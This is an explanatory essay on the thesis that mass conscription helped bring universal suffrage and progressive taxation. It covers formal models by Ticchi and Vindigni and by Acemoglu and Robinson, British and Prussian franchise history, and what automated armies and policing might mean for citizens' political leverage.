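# Would automating armies and police weaken ordinary people's hold on political power?

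## The claim that states traded votes and taxes for soldiers

Between the French Revolution and the end of the Second World War, governments in Europe and North America learned to raise armies of millions of ordinary men. In that period most of those countries also gave ordinary men the vote, and in the twentieth century they began to tax the rich heavily. Many sociologists, political scientists and economists think the military change helped to cause the other two, because governments that needed huge numbers of people to fight had to give them something in return. If so, machines that can fight and police matter for politics as well as for war, because a government with them can defend itself and keep order with fewer of its own people.

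A mass army puts a large share of a country's adult men in uniform, usually through conscription. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) defines conscription as the forced recruitment of citizens for temporary military service with little or no pay, and dates the first modern conscript army to France in the late eighteenth century. This definition excludes professional soldiers, who choose the job and live on the wage. It also excludes the men of ancient Sparta, who were all soldiers but did not leave another occupation to serve temporarily.

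The franchise, or suffrage, is the legal right to vote, and extending it means giving that right to people who lacked it. Progressive taxation takes a larger share from people with higher incomes or more wealth. Leverage is anything a group can withhold or threaten to do to make a government or company give it something.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the historical claim and the worry about machines run as follows:

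1. Rulers who faced dangerous enemies needed a great many soldiers, and needed them to fight willingly.
2. That need gave ordinary men leverage, since they could dodge service, fight badly or rebel.
3. Governments bought the men's cooperation with the vote, and with taxes that fell mainly on the rich.
4. Machines that fight and police will let governments do without most of those people.
5. Ordinary people will then lose this leverage, and governments will have one reason fewer to share power with them.

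The claim about taxes in step 3 comes mainly from Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who argue that governments taxed the rich in the two world wars to make up for what soldiers had sacrificed. The claim about votes is much older.

### From Weber to *Forged Through Fire*

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in lectures published after his death as *General Economic History* that "the basis of democratization is everywhere purely military in character." He had in mind the cities of ancient Greece and Rome and of medieval Europe. Disciplined infantry had proved better in battle than aristocrats fighting as individual champions, so cities had to arm men who were not aristocrats, and those men gained political power. "Purely" is too strong even by Weber's own account, since he added almost at once that money also played a role. One of his Roman cases also points the other way. When Germanic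 peoples invaded at the end of the second century BC, Rome had to recruit soldiers from lower down the social scale. This produced a professional army under a powerful commander but did not bring the soldiers citizenship.

Weber also cared about who owned the weapons. He thought the difference between armies whose men equip themselves and armies whose overlord supplies the horses, arms and food was as basic to social history as the difference between workers who own their tools and workers who do not. A Greek infantryman who had bought his own shield and armour could take them home, but a conscript of 1916 carried a state-issued rifle and could withhold little except his own service.

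Writers on this subject often cite Athens and medieval Europe. In the fifth century BC, Athens depended on its fleet, and the fleet depended on thousands of poor citizens to row it. According to Weber, the sailors came to dominate the assembly. Medieval lords relied on small forces of armoured horsemen and had little need to offer peasants anything. These parallels are suggestive at most, because they compare a handful of societies that differed in much besides their weapons. The Athenian bargain also left out most of the population. NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, a 2017 profile of the political scientist John Ferejohn, puts full citizens at only about 12 percent of the city's population. Weber thought the citizens had good reason to keep their numbers small, since every new citizen would have wanted a share of the tribute and booty.

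Stanislav Andreski, a Polish-born sociologist who worked in Britain, made the idea measurable in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) by introducing the military participation ratio, the share of a population that the state uses for military purposes. He expected societies with a high ratio to be less unequal. Part of the reasoning concerns loyalty. Levy (2012), citing Andreski, explains in *Rewarding Sacrifice* that the mass armies of the nineteenth century gave weapons to ordinary people, and that welfare and political rights helped bind those people to the regime. The ratio is distinct from conscription, since a country can draft a small fraction of its young men or fill a large army with volunteers. Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, therefore defines the participation rate by the size of the military relative to society, however soldiers are recruited.

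In *Rise and fall of armies*, Adams finds that the share of the population in military employment in ten European countries rose for about 900 years, then declined for a century.

Andreski was gloomy about where this would lead because he expected populations to become easier to suppress, which has little to do with recruitment. History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) quotes a forecast from the 1954 book that better transport, and the growing superiority of organized forces over unarmed people, would make "keeping down the population of the world fairly easy". The participation ratio does not measure this ability to use force at home. A government that needs fewer soldiers against foreign enemies can shrink its army and meanwhile become better or worse at suppressing its own citizens.

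Göran Therborn, a Swedish Marxist sociologist, gives war a different role in explaining how capitalist countries became democracies when capital had every reason to resist. Therborn (2021), in *The Contradictions of Capitalist Democracy*, restates his argument from a 1977 essay that democracy grew out of conflicts within capitalism, often in connection with wars between states, and under popular pressure that made it look "a lesser evil than popular rebellion or revolution". Military service is only one way war could lead to democracy. A lost war can also bring down rulers who had blocked democracy, as it did in Germany in 1918, without anyone having struck a bargain with the soldiers. So the fact that people gained the vote after a war does not show that governments granted it in exchange for military service.

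The political scientists Ferejohn and Rosenbluth give the fullest recent version of the thesis in *Forged Through Fire* (2017), which follows the bargain from Athens to the Vietnam War. In short, they argue that governments desperate for manpower "may be forced to pay more attention to the common man" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books).

The book's full argument has more conditions than the simple version of the theory. Rosa Brooks, in *Democracy Is Dependent on War*, her review of the book for the *Wall Street Journal*, points to early modern Europe as a difficult case. Gunpowder had made large armies of foot soldiers decisive, which by the simple version should have brought the vote to the poor, but for centuries it did not. Monarchs paid for their armies with plunder from the Americas or with favours to merchants. As long as they could, the two political scientists write, "blood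 did not buy voting rights". Only the wars of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries required so many men and so much money at once that rulers had to satisfy both the poor, who got universal suffrage, and the wealthy, who got protection for their property. Even then, Russia and China raised vast armies without this bargain, through coercion and propaganda.

Step 2 therefore does not follow from step 1 wherever a ruler can get soldiers by some other route. Automated force would be another such route, as silver was for the Spanish kings. Ingesson and colleagues similarly allow that oil and minerals may free a government from relying on citizen conscripts. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and do not depend on taxing their citizens, tend to respond less to those citizens' needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI by small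 steps, suggests that the same might happen in states that no longer depend on human participation for their core functions.

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth had already asked what can take the place of soldiers in stabilizing democracy "when armies no longer need flesh and blood". In the NYU Law profile, Ferejohn lists the end of conscription and the rise of the professional army before automation. The underlying fear is that democracy may wither unless ordinary people are essential to some large common undertaking, military or otherwise.

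Ferejohn says that he and his coauthor are "political scientists, not historians", and that their book draws on other scholars' research and a series of conferences with specialists. A survey of that kind is good at showing that a pattern recurs, but much worse at showing how often rulers badly needed soldiers and gave them nothing.

### Three kinds of leverage

Writers on this subject tend to run together three mechanisms that work differently and that automation would affect differently.

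Under the **quid pro quo** mechanism, rulers grant rights or benefits in exchange for military service. Ingesson and colleagues compare conscription to a tax paid in labour, and the vote to the representation that taxpayers have always demanded. On this view, citizens accept a law that compels them to fight as legitimate only if they have a say in making the laws. The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni have modelled this bargain formally. If this is how it works, the gains should go to the people liable to serve, which until recently meant men. They should be concrete benefits that a government can give to one group and not another, such as a vote or a veteran's pension. And they should come mainly during wars, when conscripts' lives are at stake. Ingesson and colleagues give an American example from the 1860s, when immigrants who formally declared their intention to become citizens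 received the vote and became eligible for the draft.

The rewards for military service vary a good deal. Levy, who calls the arrangement the "republican exchange", writes that the exchange rate between sacrifice and rights depends on, among other things, how threatened a country feels and how widely it spreads the burden. Levy also counts the voting rights that women won after wars as part of the exchange. That fits only if "service" covers much more than fighting, and broadening the term makes the theory harder to refute.

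Automation would remove the need for recruits, so people could no longer offer military service as their side of this bargain. In a country that already relies on a small volunteer army, though, little of the bargain may remain.

Under the **revolt threat**, rulers grant rights because they fear the excluded will otherwise rebel, and conscription makes rebellion more dangerous by bringing together many armed and trained men. Frightened rulers have no reason to stop at giving men the vote, and Ingesson and colleagues, who call this the mobilization mechanism, expect it to produce wider reforms as well, including the introduction of elections and an end to the monarch's control over who forms the government. They also expect the timing to differ. Soldiers who abandon the front during a war are defenceless against the foreign enemy even if they overthrow their own rulers, so the danger to rulers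 is greatest between the end of the fighting and the completion of demobilization, when the men are free to turn around and still have their rifles.

The difference in timing is an imperfect test because, as Levy points out, governments sometimes reward soldiers after a war, both to compensate them and to secure recruits for the next one. A franchise extension in 1919 could therefore be a reward for service or a concession to pressure. Who gained, and what else changed along with the vote, are probably better evidence than the date.

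Automation could reduce the threat of revolt, since smaller armies leave fewer trained veterans in the population, and automated surveillance and policing could make an uprising easier to foresee and put down. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes such a security apparatus and infers that the state would have less need to make democratic concessions and would face fewer consequences for rolling back civil liberties. Since people who have never served can also riot and strike, automating city policing may matter more here than automating armies that fight abroad.

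**Refusal of orders** occurs when soldiers or police decline to use force against their own population, or change sides. It requires neither a war nor a mass army, and a ruler who expects it has to be careful about what he commands. An old argument for conscription is similar. George Marshall, who led the United States Army in the Second World War, warned Congress against a large standing army at the disposal of schemers, and wrote that "the citizen-soldier is the guarantee against such a misuse of power". Marshall was concerned about the seizure of power at the top, which is a narrower matter than firing on a crowd, but both arguments assume that ordinary citizens in uniform are hard to use against other citizens.

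When soldiers refuse to fire, the refusal protects anyone they are unwilling to shoot. That may include women, the old and others who have never served, but it may well exclude a minority whom the soldiers regard as foreign. The benefit comes in a crisis, when somebody gives the order to fire, and it can protect existing rights as well as win new ones. How much automation weakens this protection depends heavily on the kind of machine. An uncrewed system, such as a drone or ground robot with no person aboard, often still has a human operator who could refuse. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without further human action, so nobody can refuse at the moment of firing. Refusal would have to come from the much smaller number of people who deploy, program and maintain it.

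Ordinary people can lose one kind of leverage over the state and keep another. Many democracies gave up conscription decades ago and can hardly be trading votes for soldiers today, but they still rely on human riot police, who can refuse orders.

### Creating mass inclusion and keeping it

Even if steps 1 to 3 are entirely correct and governments conceded the vote because they needed soldiers, people would not necessarily lose it when that need ended. Voters can punish a government that tries to take the vote away, and over time they acquire parties, unions and courts that have their own reasons to defend it. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire* reproduces, Ferejohn and Rosenbluth treat the fate of democracy after the forces that created it have disappeared as an open question. They ask whether the coalition between political inclusion and property will hold once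 the masses matter less to the defence of the state.

Disproving the claim that states traded votes for soldiers would not show that automated policing is safe for citizens. Even if competition between parties explains most of the spread of the vote, and military service explains little, rulers today might still be holding back because they doubt that their troops would fire on a crowd. In that case, automated policing would weaken citizens. The origins of mass inclusion and what sustains it today therefore need different evidence. Evidence about its origins comes mostly from the years before 1945. Evidence about what sustains it comes from countries that have since given up their mass armies, and from how soldiers and police behave during uprisings.

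The loss of power could also be milder than losing the vote. The publisher's description of *Forged Through Fire* says that drones give politicians less incentive to listen to their constituents, and *Gradual Disempowerment* imagines democratic procedures that survive in form but come to mean less. A count of repealed voting laws would miss this kind of decline.

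## Models of why rulers would share power with soldiers

A ruler who needs soldiers could pay them instead of giving them the vote. Giving them the vote costs the rich more, because a poor majority that can vote can tax the rich every year, in peace as well as in war. Anyone who thinks states gave people the vote in return for military service therefore has to explain why pay would not have been enough.

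Economists usually explain why rulers would share power with soldiers by pointing to the commitment problem. People do not believe a promise of future benefits when whoever makes it will later gain by breaking it. A king can promise pensions in the middle of a war, but his soldiers know that he will no longer need them once he has won. If he gives them the vote instead, that is harder to take back. Daron Acemoglu, an economist, and James Robinson, a political scientist, built much of their theory of political institutions on this problem. They shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in explaining the award, gave the problem as the reason why institutions that are bad for society as a whole often persist.

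### Money or the vote

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, apply the commitment problem to conscripts. In their model, a rich elite initially rules the country, and the poorer, more numerous citizens do all the fighting. If enough of them fight hard, the country wins. If it loses, the enemy takes a fixed share of everyone's income from then on. The size of that share represents the external threat. Defeat hurts citizens too, but each of them knows that his own effort will not decide the war, so he has no selfish reason to risk his life.

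The elite cannot simply pay for effort, because the state catches only some of the men who shirk. Instead they tax incomes, pay every citizen a regular transfer, and cut off for good anyone they catch shirking. Let *e* be the cost to a soldier of fighting hard, *d* the chance that the state catches him if he shirks, and *L* how much better off he will be, from the next period on, with a clean record than without one. He fights hard if

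β × *d* × *L* ≥ *e*,

where β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about the future. The worse the state is at spotting shirkers, the larger *L* has to be. And since *L* consists of income that arrives after the battle, it depends on whether the elite will go on paying.

During a war the elite can concede nothing and lose, promise transfers, or promise to extend the franchise when the war ends. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that nobody changes the constitution during the war, since changing it then could unsettle the country. Once the citizens have the vote, they set taxes as high as the economy will bear, and the transfers no longer depend on a promise. If the elite break either promise, the citizens refuse to fight in the next war and the country loses it.

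Soldiers in the model would believe a promise of the vote but not a promise of money, because there are two kinds of peace. Just after a war, another one is fairly likely. After a longer quiet spell it is less likely, and the elite have less to fear from soldiers who will not fight. The elite have to keep a promise of the vote only once, just after the war, while they still fear the next one. They would have to keep a promise of transfers repeatedly, including in the safest years, when breaking it is most tempting. If the risk of war were the same in both kinds of peace, the vote would have no advantage, because an elite who would honour a promise of the vote would also honour a promise of equally large transfers.

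The outcome depends on how much the elite would lose in a defeat. If the enemy would take only a little, the elite would rather lose than pay soldiers. If the enemy would take a great deal, the elite fear the next defeat so much that they would keep paying even in quiet years, so soldiers can believe a promise of money. The elite prefer giving money to giving the vote because they can offer just enough and keep power. Between these extremes, the elite want to avoid defeat, but not enough to make a promise of money believable, so they give soldiers the vote. Democracy is therefore most likely when the threat is intermediate, and only if fighting is a large enough burden on the soldiers. Soldiers who would fight for very little need only small transfers, which the elite can credibly promise.

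Ticchi and Vindigni use this result to explain why Prussia, and later Germany, built a welfare state under an autocratic government while Britain moved to full democracy. Prussia lay in the middle of Europe without natural frontiers, and its rulers feared defeat enough that their promises of social reform were believable. Defeat looked less ruinous for Britain because it was an island, so its elite's promises were less believable and it had to grant the vote. In Latin America and Africa, they argue, wars were limited, so elites conceded neither welfare nor democracy.

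Ticchi and Vindigni infer the threat from geography and do not measure it, so someone who already knows that a country became a democracy can easily place it in the middle range. They also accept that there was no European war on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars in the decades when Britain extended its franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. They attribute those reforms to fear of revolution and conflict within the elite, so their own explanation applies mainly to the British reform of 1918.

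### A worked example

This illustration, with made-up numbers, is much simpler than the paper's model. A country is at war, and its soldiers will fight if they expect transfers worth 12 afterward. The elite would lose 20 under democracy. The chance of another war is 0.3. If the elite break a promise, the soldiers will not fight next time, so the elite's expected loss from breaking it is 0.3 times their loss from a defeat. The soldiers believe the promise of 12 only if that expected loss is at least 12.

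| Cost of defeat | Average cost of breaking a promise | Do soldiers believe a promise of 12? | What the elite do | What the elite do if machines can win the war for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.5 | No | Concede nothing, since the vote costs more than defeat | Buy machines, concede nothing |
| 30 | 9 | No | Give the vote | Buy machines, concede nothing |
| 60 | 18 | Yes | Promise money | Buy machines, concede nothing |

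With these numbers, the elite give the vote if they would lose more than 20 but less than 40 in a defeat. That range disappears if the soldiers would fight for 6 or less, which matches the paper's condition that fighting must be costly enough.

Unlike in the paper, the elite in this example hand over the vote before the fighting. If they only promised it, they would break their word afterwards, because doing so would save them 20 and cost them at most 18. In the paper, the higher risk of another war just after one ends can make them keep the promise.

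The elite lose less by buying the machines than by paying the transfers, accepting democracy or suffering even the mildest defeat, so they buy the machines in every case. Citizens in the first row lose nothing, since they would have received nothing anyway. Those in the second row miss out on the vote, and those in the third miss out on the transfers.

People would lose the vote even if machines were more expensive than this. At a price of 14, the elite in the third row would still pay their soldiers 12, but the elite in the second row would buy machines and keep power. The vote is the most expensive concession, so falling machine prices would eliminate it first.

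Much depends on the assumption that machines replace soldiers fully. Suppose they do half the fighting for 4, and the remaining soldiers need only 6. When defeat costs 30, the soldiers can now believe a promise of money, because 9 is more than 6, and the elite pay a small army well and give nobody the vote. But half the soldiers might not settle for half the money, since a few specialists whom nobody can replace might well ask for more per head than a million riflemen could. The model also treats the people who build and run the machines as part of the machines' price, although they could make demands of their own.

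Machines could affect power-sharing even before they arrive, because soldiers can believe a promise only if the elite will need them again. Suppose the elite still need soldiers today, but everyone expects machines to fight most future wars, so the chance of another war that needs soldiers falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If defeat would mean a loss of 60 for the elite, their average loss from breaking a promise is now only 6. The soldiers stop believing the promise of money, and the elite have to give them the vote at once. People whose leverage is about to disappear have good reason to insist on something that is hard to take back. But in Ticchi and Vindigni's own setting, where a wartime government can only promise the vote, the expectation of machines would weaken that promise too.

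The other crucial assumption is that democracy does not yet exist. The elite in the example decide whether to share power, and the elite in the paper cannot take power back once they give it up, even by a coup. The model is therefore informative about autocracies that might have democratized but did not, and it cannot show whether voters in an existing democracy would lose the vote. It also applies only to mass armies, since Ticchi and Vindigni explicitly exclude professional volunteer forces.

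### Buying off a revolution

In the model in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the poor have leverage because they can overthrow the government. The model includes no foreign enemies. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth, an amount that varies from period to period. Usually a revolution would leave nothing worth taking. With probability *q* in each period, however, it would destroy little enough to be attractive, and the poor will revolt unless the elite give them something. In the historical cases the paper discusses, a war or a depression often created such an opportunity.

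The elite would lose everything in a revolution. They can avoid one by taxing themselves and handing out the proceeds for as long as the danger lasts, or by giving the poor the vote. The poor know that the handouts will stop when the danger passes, so even the largest handouts the elite can offer are worth less to them than democracy. In the model, this shortfall is proportional to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that the danger will be present in the next period. If *q* is above a critical value, handouts are enough to prevent a revolution, but if it is below that value, the elite have to extend the franchise.

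In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite gives money to poor people who can threaten revolution at almost any time, and gives the vote to those who can threaten it only rarely. A frequent threat makes the elite's promises believable, much as a severe foreign threat does in Ticchi and Vindigni's model. Acemoglu and Robinson use this difference in how often the poor can threaten revolution to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, introduced a welfare state without real democracy while Britain and France extended the franchise. Ticchi and Vindigni explain the German welfare state by the danger of invasion, so the contrast between Germany and Britain cannot show which model is right.

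The elite in the 2000 model have no police. In their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson let the elite use force, which destroys some fraction of everyone's income. The elite compare that loss with what they would pay in taxes under democracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a democracy would take a fifth of the elite's income. The elite would democratize if repression destroyed a quarter of it, but would repress if automated policing cut the loss to a tenth. Where money alone would satisfy the poor, the elite repress only if the loss is smaller still, because buying people off costs them less than democracy. If the loss is small enough, they repress instead of offering either money or the vote.

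In this model, the richer the elite are relative to everyone else, the more they stand to lose from democratic taxes, and the more they will spend on repression to avoid them. Machines would make repression more likely if they made policing cheaper, and more likely still if they also made their owners richer.

The simplest version of the model with repression assumes that repression always works, which leaves out the possibility that soldiers or police refuse orders. Acemoglu and Robinson mention that the Romanian army sided with demonstrators in December 1989, and later in the book they allow repression to fail. The possibility of refusal makes using force riskier for the elite, and machines that cannot refuse would remove that risk.

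### Poor voters as a commitment to arm

Vesperoni and Wärneryd (2016), in *Democracy and International Conflict*, model why a rich elite might extend the vote even if soldiers are willing to fight and there is no popular unrest. Countries compete for territory, and each gets a share equal to its share of total military strength. Everyone in a country benefits equally from the territory, but people pay for the military through a tax proportional to income. A poor voter therefore pays less than a rich one for the same gain and wants a larger military budget. By letting poorer people vote, the elite commit the country to spending more than they would choose themselves, and rivals who see this arm less. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means handing a decision to someone with different preferences, in order to influence an opponent.

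Vesperoni and Wärneryd give a numerical example with three countries. They measure each country by the income of its median voter, the one in the middle of the income ranking, adjusted for how efficiently the country turns money into military strength. The strongest country starts with the lowest figure, 0.4, and the other two start at 0.5. When all three can choose how far to extend the franchise, the strongest lowers its figure to about 0.17 and the others only to about 0.48. By the paper's formulas, this raises the strongest country's share of the territory from about 43 percent to about 70 percent. Its military strength doubles, and each rival's falls by about a third.

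The idea may explain why some elites thought a wider franchise would serve the empire, but it explains much less about redistribution. The government in this model spends money only on defence, so the new voters cannot vote themselves pensions. The model therefore leaves out the main cost to the elite of extending the franchise, and that cost is what makes their decision puzzling.

### Coherent stories and actual events

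These models show the conditions under which a selfish elite could rationally extend the vote. Some of these conditions are surprising and change how one reads the evidence. For example, if the most threatened countries in Europe did not democratize first, that counts against the simple idea that more danger brings more democracy, but not against Ticchi and Vindigni's theory. This flexibility makes their theory hard to test unless the threat is measured independently of the outcome.

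Even a model's internal consistency needs checking. In *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), Acemoglu and Robinson corrected a proposition in a paper they had published eighteen years earlier. The proposition concerned when the elite give money and when they give the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), published in the *Journal of Politics*, is a comment on that correction.

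No model can show that events happened in the way it describes. For example, two of these models have been used to explain Britain's Reform Act of 1867. Acemoglu and Robinson point to the riots in Hyde Park the year before. Vesperoni and Wärneryd point to an 1872 speech in which Benjamin Disraeli, who had led the reform through Parliament, said that working people were proud of the empire and wanted to keep it. Both explanations are coherent. Choosing between them requires evidence about what ministers feared and wanted at the time, and a speech made five years later is weak evidence of that.

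Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the Reform Act of 1832, as saying that he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. Martin Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey and that his statements do not support their thesis. If Osborne is right, their model loses one of its best-known historical illustrations, though its mathematics is unaffected.

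A broader reason to doubt these models is that they all assume an elite decides to share power. Daniel Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined every democratization since 1800 and found that theories of deliberate choice may help explain up to about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, the evidence suggests that rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened their hold on power. The third is an upper limit for several theories combined, including the theory that rulers share power to prevent revolution, so presumably fewer democratizations came from rulers sharing power to motivate soldiers. Machines that removed the need to bargain with soldiers would not stop rulers from making mistakes, though machines that obeyed every order might help rulers survive some of them.

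### Replacing soldiers or replacing police

The models disagree most usefully about which machines matter. The table shows what each implies for a government that has not yet shared power.

| Model | Machines replace soldiers but not police | Machines replace police but not soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Ticchi and Vindigni | The elite lose their reason to offer soldiers money or the vote | The reason remains, because soldiers can still withhold effort |
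| Acemoglu and Robinson | The reason to concede remains, because the poor can still revolt | Cheap repression can replace both money and the vote |
| Vesperoni and Wärneryd | The reason to extend the franchise remains | The reason to extend the franchise remains |

In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, automated surveillance could weaken soldiers without replacing any of them. When shirkers are easier to detect, a smaller transfer is enough to make men fight, and soldiers are more likely to believe a smaller promise. Some governments that would otherwise have had to grant the vote could then offer money instead.

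In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the effect of policing machines depends on whether they make repression cheap or only make revolts rare. If surveillance breaks up most conspiracies but a serious revolt would still be very costly to put down, *q*, the chance of a serious threat, falls, and the elite have to extend the vote when one does arise. They can avoid concessions entirely only if repression is cheap. The model also treats soldiers and police as more separate than they are, since many governments send the army against their own people. A military robot that can clear a city square therefore belongs in the right-hand column, regardless of its intended use.

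In Vesperoni and Wärneryd's model, better weapons could even encourage the elite to extend the franchise. A country that gets more military strength for its money moves closer to the dominant position in which the elite gain most from delegating to poorer voters. This holds only if the elite have no other way to commit to high military spending.

All of this concerns governments that are still deciding whether to share power. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model, like Ticchi and Vindigni's, assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote after granting it. Acemoglu and Robinson drop that assumption in their book, where democracy lasts only if the elite have no strong incentive to overthrow it. A coup needs people to carry it out and others to hold down the population afterwards. If machines could do both jobs, a coup would be easier, and by the book's logic even long-established democracies would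 be less secure.

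## Country histories of war and the right to vote

The quid pro quo mechanism and the revolt threat imply different things about who would gain the vote and when. The histories of Britain, Germany, Sweden and Canada let us compare these expectations with what parliaments did and what their members said. Speeches are only a rough guide to motive, since a minister who fears his own soldiers has good reason not to say so, but they show which arguments politicians expected to work.

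### Britain in 1918

Before the First World War, a British man could generally vote only if he owned or rented property and had lived there for twelve months. According to Peplow (2018), in *The Representation of the People Act, 1918*, this excluded men who lived with their parents or in barracks, or who had recently moved. These men had so little in common that they never campaigned for the vote together.

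Millions of men left home during the war to fight or make munitions, and at first many of them lost their votes because they lost their place on the electoral register. Parliament introduced conscription in January 1916. That August, with the army fighting on the Somme, the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told the Commons that one simple remedy appealed to everybody: giving the vote to every soldier and sailor at once. "If they are fit to fight they are fit to vote," called out Will Thorne, a Labour MP. Asquith replied that Thorne had put it in a nutshell, but he rejected the idea.

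Asquith's reasons appear in *HC Deb 14 August 1916 vol 85 cc1447-64* (1916), from Hansard, the official record of debates. He argued that nobody could say which constituency a man in Mesopotamia should vote in, and that the generals objected to holding an election at the front. If service earned the vote, he added, munitions workers had earned it too, and so had women, whose case he called "unanswerable" on those terms, although he did not want to enfranchise them. He offered only to ensure that war service did not take away a vote men already had or were on the way to getting. The army already badly needed men, so need alone was not enough to widen the franchise.

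A conference of politicians from all parties, chaired by the Speaker of the Commons, then worked out a compromise. The Home Secretary, George Cave, presented it in May 1917, two months after the fall of the Tsar. In Hansard's *House of Commons* (1917), Cave gives several reasons for adding more men to the register. He says that earlier extensions of the vote had brought "contentment and stability" and spared Britain the civil turmoil of other European countries. He also says that the spirit all classes had shown in the war had removed old misunderstandings, and that it would be "monstrous" to leave out soldiers, sailors and army nurses who would fail to qualify because they were away serving. The first reason is a mild version of the revolt threat, and the last is about fairness to people who served.

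The Act became law in February 1918, nine months before the fighting ended, and Peplow reports that the electorate grew from 7.9 million to 21.4 million. The historian Nicoletta Gullace, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, counts 5 million men and nearly 9 million women among the new voters. Cave had forecast about 2 million men and 6 million women. Ministers therefore thought they were giving the vote to far fewer people than they did, and a historian who infers their fear or gratitude from the final numbers will overestimate it.

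Some details look like a reward for service. Men in the forces could vote from 19, other men from 21 and women from 30. Conscientious objectors who had refused war work lost the vote for five years after the war. But most of the new voters had not fought, and Parliament could not conscript the women among them. Parliament also widened the franchise on the same terms in Ireland, where the government never managed to impose conscription.

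MPs disagreed about whether the vote was a reward for fighting. Hansard's *HC Deb 25 June 1917 vol 95 cc59-170* (1917) records that one MP was "dumbfounded" by the first draft of the bill, which gave soldiers the vote only for the war and the twelve months after it. A temporary vote would have been worth little more than a promise of money, and the government dropped the limit. In November, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 20 November 1917 vol 99 cc1047-82* (1917), Colonel Leslie Wilson asked for votes at 19 for men who had served abroad and insisted that this was a right and not a reward. Major Rowland Hunt wanted much more, and complained that Cave had refused to accept fighting as a reason to give men the vote. Hunt asked whether men who came home to find they had no power would not be justified in "taking it by force". Nobody seconded his amendment, and Cave accused him of grossly misrepresenting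 the bill.

Asquith and Cave talked mainly about what the country owed to people who had served, and hardly at all about getting more effort out of them. Conscription had been in force for two years by the time the Act passed, so the government had not needed to offer the vote to get recruits. The Liberal government had also introduced a bill in 1912, before the war, that would have simplified and widened the male franchise. The war probably brought the change forward and made it larger, chiefly because the old residence rule had become indefensible. Military service can still lead to votes in this way, but it depends more on a sense of fairness than on soldiers' power to withhold anything. An army of machines would remove the grounds for an appeal to fairness too, because nobody would be making the sacrifice.

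### Germany and Prussia

Mass armies did not reliably lead to equal votes. Prussia, the largest German state, adopted general conscription in 1814, a century before Britain, but kept one of the most unequal electoral systems in Europe until 1918.

Prussia's three-class franchise weighted men's votes by the tax they paid. Suppose the men of a district paid 3,000 thalers in total. The few richest, who together paid the first 1,000, formed one class. Those who paid the next 1,000 formed the second, and everyone else belonged to the third. Each class chose a third of the electors, who then chose the members of parliament. Most adult men could vote, but a factory owner's vote could count for as much as the votes of hundreds of his workers. Deutschlandmuseum's *The rich are more equal than others* traces the constitution of 1850 to the revolution of March 1848, after which the king felt he had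 to make some concessions even though he had regained the upper hand. The revolution failed, but it helped ordinary Prussian men gain a vote, though one with little weight.

Manhood suffrage for Germany's national parliament predates the war of 1870–71 against France, to which some studies tie it. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, proposed a parliament based on universal suffrage on 9 April 1866, while preparing for war with Austria. GHDI's *Prussia's Federal Reform Proposal (April 9, 1866)*, from a collection of translated sources on German history, presents this as a bid for liberal and nationalist support that Bismarck knew Austria could not match. According to GHDI, men first voted under the new suffrage on 12 February 1867, to elect a parliament for the Prussian-dominated North German Confederation. The German Empire adopted the same suffrage in 1871.

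The vote was not a reward for soldiers either. GHDI's *Electoral Law for the Reichstag of the North German Confederation*, a law of 1869, sets the voting age at 25 and suspends enlisted men's right to vote during active service. Conscripts usually served in their early twenties, so the state drafted most of them years before they were old enough to vote.

Bismarck also had domestic uses for mass suffrage. The 1866 proposal describes it as "more conducive to the conservative principle" than the alternatives, and Macmillan's *Taming the German Parliament*, a textbook chapter, explains that it offered him a way to bypass the middle class. Earlier in the decade, liberals in the Prussian parliament had refused to fund the king's army reforms. Delbrück (1912), in *Bismarck's Last Political Idea*, cites evidence that Bismarck considered imposing universal suffrage on Prussia during that conflict,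 so the idea was more than a trick against Austria. The conflict was about the army, but soldiers took no part in it. Bismarck also gave up fairly little power by granting the vote, because the new parliament could not choose or dismiss the government.

The First World War is a better test because Germany needed millions of men for four years. In GHDI's *Bethmann Hollweg on Constitutional Reform (March 1917)*, the chancellor tells the Prussian parliament that rich and poor have sacrificed equally. He warns that unless the country acts on this, including by reforming the suffrage, it will face "internal shocks" that no one can grasp. He was appealing to both wartime service and the danger of revolt, and it is impossible to say which mattered more to him.

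Three weeks later the Kaiser declared that there was no room left for the three-class franchise, but postponed the reform until the soldiers were home. GHDI's *Wilhelm II's "Easter Message" (April 7, 1917)* judges the wording so ambiguous that it carried little credibility. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, soldiers can believe a promise like this one, but the Prussian elite broke it before the war ended. In May 1918 a cable in a New Zealand newspaper, Dominion's *Prussian Franchise* (1918), reported that the lower house had rejected equal suffrage by 225 votes to 180. Four months later the bills were before the upper house with no solution in sight, according to The Colonist's *The Prussian Franchise* (1918).

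In the models, the elite is a single actor, but in Prussia it was at least two. The Kaiser and his chancellor were responsible for the war and wanted the soldiers' goodwill. But voting reform needed the consent of a parliament elected under the three-class franchise, and many of its members would have been voting away their own seats. A ruler's need for soldiers gives the soldiers little leverage over landowners who can veto voting reform.

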